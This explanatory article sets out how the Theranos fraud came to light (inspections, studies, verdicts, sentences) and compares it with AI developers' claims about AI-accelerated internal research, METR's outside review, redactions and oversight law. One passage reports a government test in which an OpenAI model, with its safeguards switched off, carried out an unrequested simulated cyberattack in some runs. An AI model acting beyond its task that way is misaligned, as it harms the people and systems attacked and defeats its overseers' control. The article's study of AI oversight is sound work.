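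Theranos limited the FDA's check to a favourable case, its herpes test. The FDA's conclusion was sound for HSV-1, and someone deciding whether to take that test could rely on it. But an investor needed to know what share of Theranos's tests the agency had examined, which was one out of more than 200, or less than 0.5%.

Pfizer never validated Theranos's device. Theranos wrote the supposed validation report itself, so the report was no evidence of what Pfizer thought. It may also have done more damage than an open refusal to allow independent tests, because an investor who believed that Pfizer had tested the device had little reason to pay for another test.

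Investors could have exposed the false report by calling Pfizer. Calling the FDA about the herpes test would not have helped, because the FDA had cleared the test and would have confirmed that.

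## What ended the concealment, and what did the courts decide?

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung had complained about the Edison in early 2014, but more than a year later most people outside Theranos still did not know anything was wrong. In the second half of 2015, a newspaper, two federal agencies and a group of medical researchers all examined Theranos, and each could do so without relying on Holmes's goodwill.

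### The newspaper and the FDA

John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* could ask people who had worked in the laboratory which machines Theranos used, whereas investors who asked got their answer from Holmes. Some of the laboratory workers talked to him despite threats from the company's lawyers. In October 2015 the *Journal* reported that Theranos had run only about a dozen of its hundreds of tests on its own technology, and with questionable accuracy, as Scripps News' *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026) recounts.

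A newspaper cannot force a company to open its files, though, and the board still backed Holmes. FDA inspectors could enter without her permission, and they had already visited that August. According to G2 Intelligence, a trade publisher for laboratories, the agency released documents that year showing that it had classified the nanotainer more strictly and had concerns about the company's operations. This was a serious problem for a business that depended on the container, but the documents did not show whether patients' results were right.

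### What CMS found

CMS inspectors arrived unannounced in late 2015. They had the same legal power as the inspectors who had visited in 2013 and seen only conventional machines, but this time they also had complaints to follow up. *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), CMS's letter of 18 March, calls the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", meaning that it was also partly a routine renewal. The inspectors finished their on-site work on 20 November 2015 and received the last important records from Theranos on 23 December.

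In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the laboratory had failed five of the broad conditions for certification. One failure, in hematology (the testing of blood cells and clotting), put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) quoted the agency's definition of the term as a violation that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm or death. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had any hematology failure at this level.

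CMS at first published the letter without the findings behind it. A spokesperson told KQED that the agency could release them only after approving Theranos's plan to correct the problems. The *Journal* again learned the details from people who had seen the report. Theranos had run a clotting test on 81 patients over six months despite erratic quality-control results. Doctors use the test to set doses of blood thinners such as warfarin, so a wrong result can lead to a dangerous dose.

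The inspection's most alarming finding concerned clotting tests, which the Edison could not run. The mistake was in how Theranos operated other equipment, and a laboratory with no invention to hide could have made it too.

The Edison findings became public at the end of March, when CMS released a redacted version of its 121-page report and the *Journal* reviewed the full one. Fortune (2016) reported that in October 2014, 29% of quality-control checks on the company's own devices fell outside the range that Theranos itself considered acceptable. Cheung estimated at trial that about one check in four failed. Laboratories commonly set the range at two standard deviations on either side of the known value, and a properly working machine falls outside that range about 5% of the time by chance. If Theranos used that range, its devices failed nearly six times as often as they should have.

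Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests* gives the results of checks on the Edison's vitamin B12 test in January 2015. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, ranged from 34.3% to 48.5%. Theranos's own limit was 15%. If a patient had a healthy level of 400 picograms per millilitre, the coefficient was 40% and the errors followed a bell curve, about one result in ten would fall below 200, a common cutoff for deficiency.

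For vitamin D, the inspectors compared Edison results with those of standard machines on the same blood, using only nine samples, which they picked at random from an internal Theranos study. Managed Care's *Federal Report* puts the gap at between 21% and 130%. Holmes had refused to let Walgreens's consultant compare her results with another laboratory's, although Theranos had a similar comparison in its own files.

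The inspectors also found unqualified or poorly trained staff and freezers at the wrong temperature, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*. Sten Westgard (2016), whose family firm teaches quality control to laboratories, called the report "as bad an inspection report as I have ever seen".

### How Theranos came to void every Edison result

Theranos replied to CMS on 12 February 2016. Five weeks later, CMS rejected the reply as incomplete and said it showed "a lack of understanding of the CLIA requirements". Among the faults was a log entry that dated a check on a batch of bacterial growth medium to 14 January, four days before the batch arrived. A reviewer had passed the entry without comment.

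CMS cited Theranos for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, eight months after the launch. Theranos answered that staff had run checks before then, and its data supported this. But CMS objected that the company had not explained how staff decided how many checks to run or what counted as a pass. Without set rules, staff can easily explain away a failed check. *Startup Ethics*, an article on the conduct of Theranos's scientists and engineers, reports that an Edison failed two checks in front of Cheung, and that a colleague then deleted two data points as outliers and tested the patient's sample anyway.

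In the same reply, Theranos proposed to withdraw some of the Edison's results. Staff would calculate the coefficient of variation for each batch of ten quality-control data points and void patients' results from any period in which it exceeded 30%. That was twice the 15% limit in the company's own standards, so Theranos would have kept many results that should have failed at the time.

Holmes had hired Das as laboratory director largely to deal with CMS. He and his staff widened the review to include all the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, the original validation reports, and the distribution of patients' results. According to the Ninth Circuit, they concluded that there was "a possible patient impact for every test reported" from the Edison. Das judged the machine unsuitable for clinical use and told Holmes that the instruments apparently had not performed "from the very beginning".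 She blamed the way the laboratory had been run, but he was not convinced.

Theranos then voided every patient result the Edison had produced, which meant telling doctors to disregard them. Many may have been close to correct, but Theranos could no longer tell which.

Holmes later attributed the voiding to "an abundance of caution", and her lawyers tried to keep it from the jury. American courts usually exclude evidence that a defendant fixed a problem afterwards, because admitting it would discourage people from fixing things, but the rule does not protect steps that the law required. Judge Davila let Das testify about the voiding, which implied that he did not consider it voluntary. The appeals court accepted this but noted that the evidence could have supported either view. The timing supports Davila's view. Theranos had offered a much smaller withdrawal in February, and Dark Daily reported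 that CMS was by then proposing to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban its owners from the business for two years.

### A test with the researchers' own volunteers

CMS inspectors worked from records that Theranos had made, but a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York used fresh blood. In *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) had 60 healthy adults take 22 common tests at Theranos and at the two largest American laboratory companies, Quest and LabCorp. All three companies tested the same people, so their results should have been close.

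Theranos flagged results as outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. Laboratories usually set the normal range to cover 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who takes 22 tests should expect about one flag, or nearly two at 1.6 times that rate. An extra flag often sends a healthy person back to the doctor for another blood test.

The study had no independent correct value for each sample, so a disagreement alone did not show which company was wrong. Quest's and LabCorp's results sometimes differed from each other too, and results for 15 of the 22 tests differed significantly among the three services. But Kidd and colleagues found that Theranos's results for cholesterol and other blood fats were not equivalent to those of its rivals.

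The Edison could not run general chemistry tests such as cholesterol, so the study provides little evidence about that machine. It measured the results customers received from Theranos, whichever machine produced them. But it shows that an outsider could easily have made such a comparison, because Holmes could hardly refuse 60 people who wanted to buy blood tests. Any investor could have paid for a small version of this study from September 2013 onward.

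### The lost database

Nobody has established what share of all Theranos test results were wrong, the figure that would matter most to patients. The main source for working it out no longer exists.

Theranos kept patient results and quality-control data in a custom database called the Laboratory Information System. According to the law firm Sidley's account of an August 2021 ruling by Davila, prosecutors asked for a copy in June 2018. The next day, a lawyer at the law firm WilmerHale emailed Theranos's in-house counsel about handing it over to "let them figure it out", adding that the government "won't know what to do with it".

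The copy needed both a password and a separate encryption key to open. Theranos delivered it with the password on 27 August 2018, and the covering email did not mention the key. The company then started dismantling the original, and by 31 August it had moved out of the building that housed the hardware. Prosecutors spent that autumn trying to open the copy and learned only in late 2020 that nobody had the key.

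Holmes's lawyers argued at first that losing the database hurt her defense because it could have shown what proportion of the tests were accurate. They asked Davila to exclude customer complaints and test results because prosecutors had failed to preserve it. He refused because the government had never held a working copy and had only four days between receiving the locked copy and the dismantling of the original. He also thought the database's value to her was speculative, because nobody could tell which results were correct without outside data.

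He was right about that, but investigators could have used the database to find the outside data. They could have drawn a random sample of patients, asked their doctors for results from other laboratories at about the same time, and compared them with Theranos's. They could also have separated the Edison's results from those of the Siemens machines. Without the database, both sides at trial had to rely on individual patients and on the quality-control records that had survived elsewhere.

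It is unclear whether someone destroyed the database on purpose. The emails show that lawyers were in no hurry to help, and Theranos staff knew that the system might be impossible to rebuild. But the company was also collapsing and moving out of its offices that week. Davila's ruling concerned the government's conduct, and he did not decide why Theranos had dismantled the system.

### The settlement and the verdicts

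Holmes settled with the SEC in March 2018, but Balwani did not. She gave up her voting control, paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

The criminal charges covered two alleged schemes, one against investors and one against patients. Davila ordered separate trials because Holmes alleged that Balwani had abused her during their relationship. Each trial lasted nearly four months. The juries reached these verdicts:

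| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors from late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, three investors from 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud, patients | Not guilty on three counts, fourth dismissed | Guilty on four counts |

Holmes was convicted on counts involving three investors, Brian Grossman of PFM, Lisa Peterson of the DeVos family office, and Daniel Mosley. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so the reason for the split on patients can only be inferred. Patients had read advertisements and received results, but they had not met Holmes in person as the investors had. Balwani ran the laboratory's operations, and the Ninth Circuit noted evidence linking him to the inaccurate results and to buying advertising in Arizona.

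### What the verdicts say about the machine

The convictions establish that Holmes and Balwani deceived investors, but not how accurate the Edison was. A juror in Holmes's trial could have thought the Edison was a fairly good machine and still voted to convict, because prosecutors also presented evidence that she lied about Theranos's finances, its work for the military, its use of other companies' machines and the drug companies' supposed approval.

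Davila also told jurors that they could consider the CMS report only as evidence of Holmes's state of mind, and could not find her guilty merely because the laboratory had broken regulations.

The verdicts on the patient charges also don't show whether Theranos's technology worked. The jury that acquitted Holmes on these charges could have believed that patients got bad results but doubted that she meant to cheat them. Balwani was convicted, but the charges covered Theranos's tests on any machine, not just the Edison. One patient testified that she had received a positive HIV result and that two later tests were negative. Theranos had never run HIV tests on its own device, though prosecutors thought it had when they drew up the indictment.

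On appeal, Holmes and Balwani challenged the evidence about the accuracy of Theranos's tests. American judges are supposed to check that an expert's methods are reliable before the expert gives an opinion to a jury. Das and two other former laboratory directors had testified as ordinary witnesses, without that check. The Ninth Circuit agreed that parts of their testimony were expert opinion, but it upheld the convictions because the three would easily have qualified as experts and the other evidence was strong.

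The court had no such difficulty with Cheung. Using a comparison from Davila, it said that someone who isn't an engineer can conclude that a toaster model has a fault after seeing several toasters of that model burn the bread.

The best evidence against the Edison still comes from Theranos's own failed quality-control checks, its internal vitamin D comparison and Das's review. All three went against the company's interests, and together they make a strong case that the machine was too unreliable for patients. They don't establish an error rate or show whether a better-run company could eventually have made the idea work.

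### Sentences, restitution and the last appeals

Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison, the bottom of the recommended range, and Balwani to 155 months. He also ordered them to repay $452 million between them. About $397 million of this is owed to twelve investors, and the rest to Walgreens and Safeway. Rupert Murdoch is owed the most, almost $125 million. Richard Kovacevich, the director who had asked whether Theranos ran its tests on the Edison, is owed about $4 million. The victims will probably recover little of the money. While Balwani is in prison, his minimum payment is $25 a quarter.

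In setting the sentences, Davila had put the loss at only $120 million. The two figures differ because, for sentencing, he had to give the defendants credit for whatever the shares were still worth after the fraud came out. For restitution, he ordered repayment of the full investments, less what Theranos had already paid in settlements. The Ninth Circuit held that he should have considered a credit for the shares in restitution too, but that the omission made no difference because the investors had never been able to sell them.

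The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and restitution in February 2025. On 22 December 2025 it issued an amended opinion with the same result and refused to rehear the case.

Balwani then went to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had applied the wrong standard to his claim that prosecutors left false testimony uncorrected (Berg, 2026, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). The claim had some substance, because an investor had testified that Holmes said on a recorded call that the military was using Theranos devices on its helicopters, and the recording contains no such explicit statement. But the Ninth Circuit did not think the mistake had affected the outcome, since at least two other witnesses had given the jury similar evidence about the helicopters.

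*Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (Field, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Supreme Court had declined to hear Balwani's case. The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning. Balwani's sentence remains 155 months.

In March 2026 Davila cut Holmes's sentence to 123 months under a retroactive change in the sentencing guidelines for people with no criminal record. Prosecutors had objected that she had not accepted responsibility and had paid back very little. Davila wrote that the reduction "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes", according to Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* (2026).

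Holmes is in a minimum-security prison camp in Bryan, Texas. The authorities plan to move her to a halfway house near Austin on 23 August 2027 and to release her on 22 February 2030. She has asked President Trump to release her early. In September 2026 the Justice Department still listed that request as pending, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea* (2026).

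## What do AI developers claim about their own research, and who can check it?

The Mount Sinai researchers could test Theranos because it sold blood tests to anyone who walked into one of its centres. Outsiders cannot buy access to an AI developer's internal research in the same way, and most of what the public knows about that research comes from the developers. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both volunteered a good deal of information about it and said that their AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building better ones.

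If that trend continued far enough, it would end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Neither company claims to have reached that point. Their claims are about how far along they are, which is much harder to define than the number of blood tests a machine can run.

### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on its own progress. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

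In a footnote, Anthropic defines its 80% figure as the share of lines of code merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders had earlier given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

Other figures have circulated for what seems to be the same measure. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI wrote 100% of his code, while an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked into that remark in *Is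 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and estimated that the average for merged code across the company was closer to 50%.

All of these figures could be accurate. Cherny was describing one engineer, Amodei some teams, and the later figure covers a whole company at a time when the share was rising fast. But someone who remembers only "90% of the code" cannot tell which of these it referred to.

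Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

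These caveats are unusually frank, and Holmes offered investors nothing like them. Still, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the poll because readers could not tell what the question was or how long people had spent answering. It suggested that Anthropic either publish those details or say plainly that it did not think the poll meant much. It also called for senior people at Anthropic to give their own estimates, using precise definitions.

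### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September Anthropic made a broader claim, about its AI research and development (R&D) as a whole. It said Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure, which Anthropic published with three measurements of the pace of AI development. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's own scale at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. A reader who saw only the Reuters headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, might well have missed that humans supervise the work.

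Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. An AI rater may overstate how much of the work AI led, but the February figure offers some reassurance. Ordinary assistance was already common that month, so if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a rater that often mistook assistance for leadership would have reported far more than 1%. The later figure could still be too high if a newer model overstated AI's role more often, or if the work had come to look more independent than it was.

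The choice of cases can affect a result as much as the choice of judge. *When AI builds itself* describes a test Anthropic ran on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

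Anthropic published both results and said that the first set was not a fair comparison between people and models. It had picked those moments to track how models improved, and they do that reasonably well, since the best model of November 2025 had won only 51%. But a company that wanted to impress investors could have reported only the 64%, without falsifying any data.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

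On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated research intern by September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

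OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements. The announcement does not give a success rate at which a system would count as an intern, and a system "can" carry out three-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten. An outsider with all of OpenAI's data could therefore still disagree about whether the company had met its goal.

The supporting figures mostly measure how much researchers use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a single agent running around the clock uses three a day, whether or not it produces anything useful. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running,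 but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The analysis also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning was a very small part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI said people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and it expected overall progress to be slower than these measures might suggest.

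### From faster coding to faster research

An accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding can give a badly wrong impression of how much it speeds up research. Suppose a company's researchers spend 30% of their time coding, and AI cuts that time by 80%. In a project that used to take 100 hours, coding falls from 30 hours to 6, and the other 70 hours stay the same. The project now takes 76 hours, so research is about 1.3 times as fast.

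The company could truthfully announce that AI does 80% of its coding. A listener who took this to mean 80% of its research would think the research was going five times as fast.

More generally, if coding takes a fraction *p* of research time and AI removes a fraction *r* of that, research runs 1 / (1 − *pr*) times as fast. In this example, removing all the coding would make research only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to save half of all research time, so it would need to help with other parts of the job as well. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic cites it and has found that human review becomes a bottleneck once Claude writes so much of the code.

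The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects, which may make it too pessimistic. When code takes less effort to write, people write code they would never have bothered with before. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. No manager would have paid for four years of that work, so although the fixes had some value to the company, it was presumably less than four years' salary.

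The calculation may also be too optimistic, because experiments need computing power as well as code. If researchers already have to wait for chips, writing experiments faster makes the queue longer. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that its computing power had also grown significantly. Its published figures do not separate the effect of faster coding from the effect of more computing power.

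### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders can learn about AI systems in several ways, but the developer controls a different part of each. A system card is the developer's own report on a model, usually published when the model is released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what models can do and has begun to examine developers' internal data.

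| Kind of check | Who chooses the model | Who chooses the tasks or questions | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| METR evaluation of a new model | Developer offers it | METR | METR, after the developer's review |
| METR review of internal data | Developer grants access | METR | METR, but the developer can redact |
| AISI test | Developer offers it | AISI | AISI, which withholds sensitive details |
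| Academic trial of a released model | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |

Academic researchers have the most freedom, but they can usually study only models already for sale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

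This is a good design, because the agents could not have found the answers online and the judges knew the problem well. But two cases are very few. Judges who would accept half of an agent's results would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time. The findings also fit OpenAI's claim better than they may seem to, because the research intern only had to do well-defined tasks, whereas these questions were open-ended.

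Randomised trials of productivity face a different problem, because programmers have become used to working with AI. In 2025 METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI on, and found that they took 19% longer with AI although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but when METR tried a new study, the developers' reliance on AI affected which tasks they were willing to submit. One of them compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If programmers keep back the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will underestimate its benefit. In a February update, METR (2026) considered addressing this with shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay.

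AISI can test models before release. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that the institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities that customers would never see, but they do not measure how much a model speeds up its developer's research.

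METR has also seen unreleased systems. For a report in May, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It takes no payment for evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers have provided free access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR is more independent than a consultant the developer pays, but it can examine only what a developer allows, whereas CMS could enter the Theranos laboratory without Holmes's permission.

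Even when a developer gives it access, METR has to take some things on trust. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on the company's answers to an "assurance checklist", which METR (2025) said had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Some details of the checklist were redacted from the public version. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions or tone.

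When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that year, it read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR said afterwards that it had assumed good faith on many points, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look so far at research inside an AI developer took place between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data covered several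 unreleased models, including three that Anthropic had finished training since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

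The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. METR said Anthropic's ratio might be higher because its earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

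METR's figure also depended on which models it had access to. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who used the same method only on public models could not have discovered this.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training computing power faster than before. METR guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. They told METR that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts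 of training, but that they saw early signs this might change.

Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where people using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Under Amdahl's law, both figures could be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at tasks that had originally taken up about 55% of the work, and no faster at the rest, the whole company would move twice as fast. But people answering a quick poll more likely overestimated.

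METR also listed reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterward look like an acceleration.

### What Anthropic had said in August

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

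A number just under two is, strictly, "not yet" two, but a reader of the public report would probably have imagined a much lower one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference mattered because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for AI research that are meant to give early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted by the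 blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR had found a smaller problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown it non-public evidence, including the questions from an internal staff survey and details of the follow-up with participants. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. The miscount may have been an honest mistake, but a reader who saw only the summary could not have caught it.

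### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages on the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

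Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety commitments, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were "commercially sensitive" and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

Holmes also said she was protecting a method from competitors. But she used secrecy to keep Walgreens from learning whose machines ran the tests, whereas Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation, see the evidence and publish a conclusion less favourable to the August report than the company's own. METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This is fair, because the public can now compare the two organisations' interpretations but still cannot read most of the evidence.

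### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models, with stricter requirements for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. In the report, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any.

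Most of what the public can read therefore depends on a developer releasing a model, but the Act also requires the framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public has no right to see these summaries. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

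A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can at least learn from the description that something is missing, but the developer is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret.

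The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

This rule probably would not cover an exaggerated claim that a model leads 26% of a company's research, because that claim is more about productivity than catastrophe. It is more likely to cover a false claim that a model had not crossed a danger threshold, if that threshold is in the framework the company publishes under the Act. The distinction is awkward because a company could base both claims on the same internal data.

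New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union's powers are stronger on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that answers a request for documents with incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

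However, the AI Act mainly governs models that a company has placed on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes will often be exempt too. It is therefore much easier for the Commission to examine a model that Europeans already use than a newer one that the company is using internally to build the next.

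Securities law may cover more of a developer's research than any of these. It prohibits materially false statements and misleading half-truths to investors on any subject, and the SEC used it against Theranos even though the company was private. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, reports that Anthropic shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Investors in an AI developer care how fast its research is moving. But securities law mostly punishes false statements after the fact, and someone must first discover that they were false.

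### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could check claims about internal research, but only if the company asks it to and hands over the records.

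In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models. He proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems and records. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and spoke of giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

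An embedded evaluator could notice things a visitor would miss. METR said its view of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research changed several times during its eleven weeks there, so a team that left after two weeks might have reached a different conclusion. A long stay would also make it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection, as Theranos did when it kept inspectors on a route past conventional machines.

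McCandlish said on 5 November that work on METR's assessment had begun well before these pledges and was separate from the embedded evaluators, though he thought it showed why evaluators were a good idea. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast its research was moving and where it stood against its safety thresholds.

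## Which of Theranos's methods could make an AI developer's research look better than it is?

Theranos credited its own machine with results that came from other companies' analyzers. An AI developer could similarly credit a model with work that people did, or that the model did only with undisclosed help. There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other leading developer has deceived people this way, but US authorities say the founder of a small shopping company did.

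### Hidden workers at Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in New York in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI picked the size, filled in the address and payment details, and confirmed the order. In April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) says he raised over $42 million.

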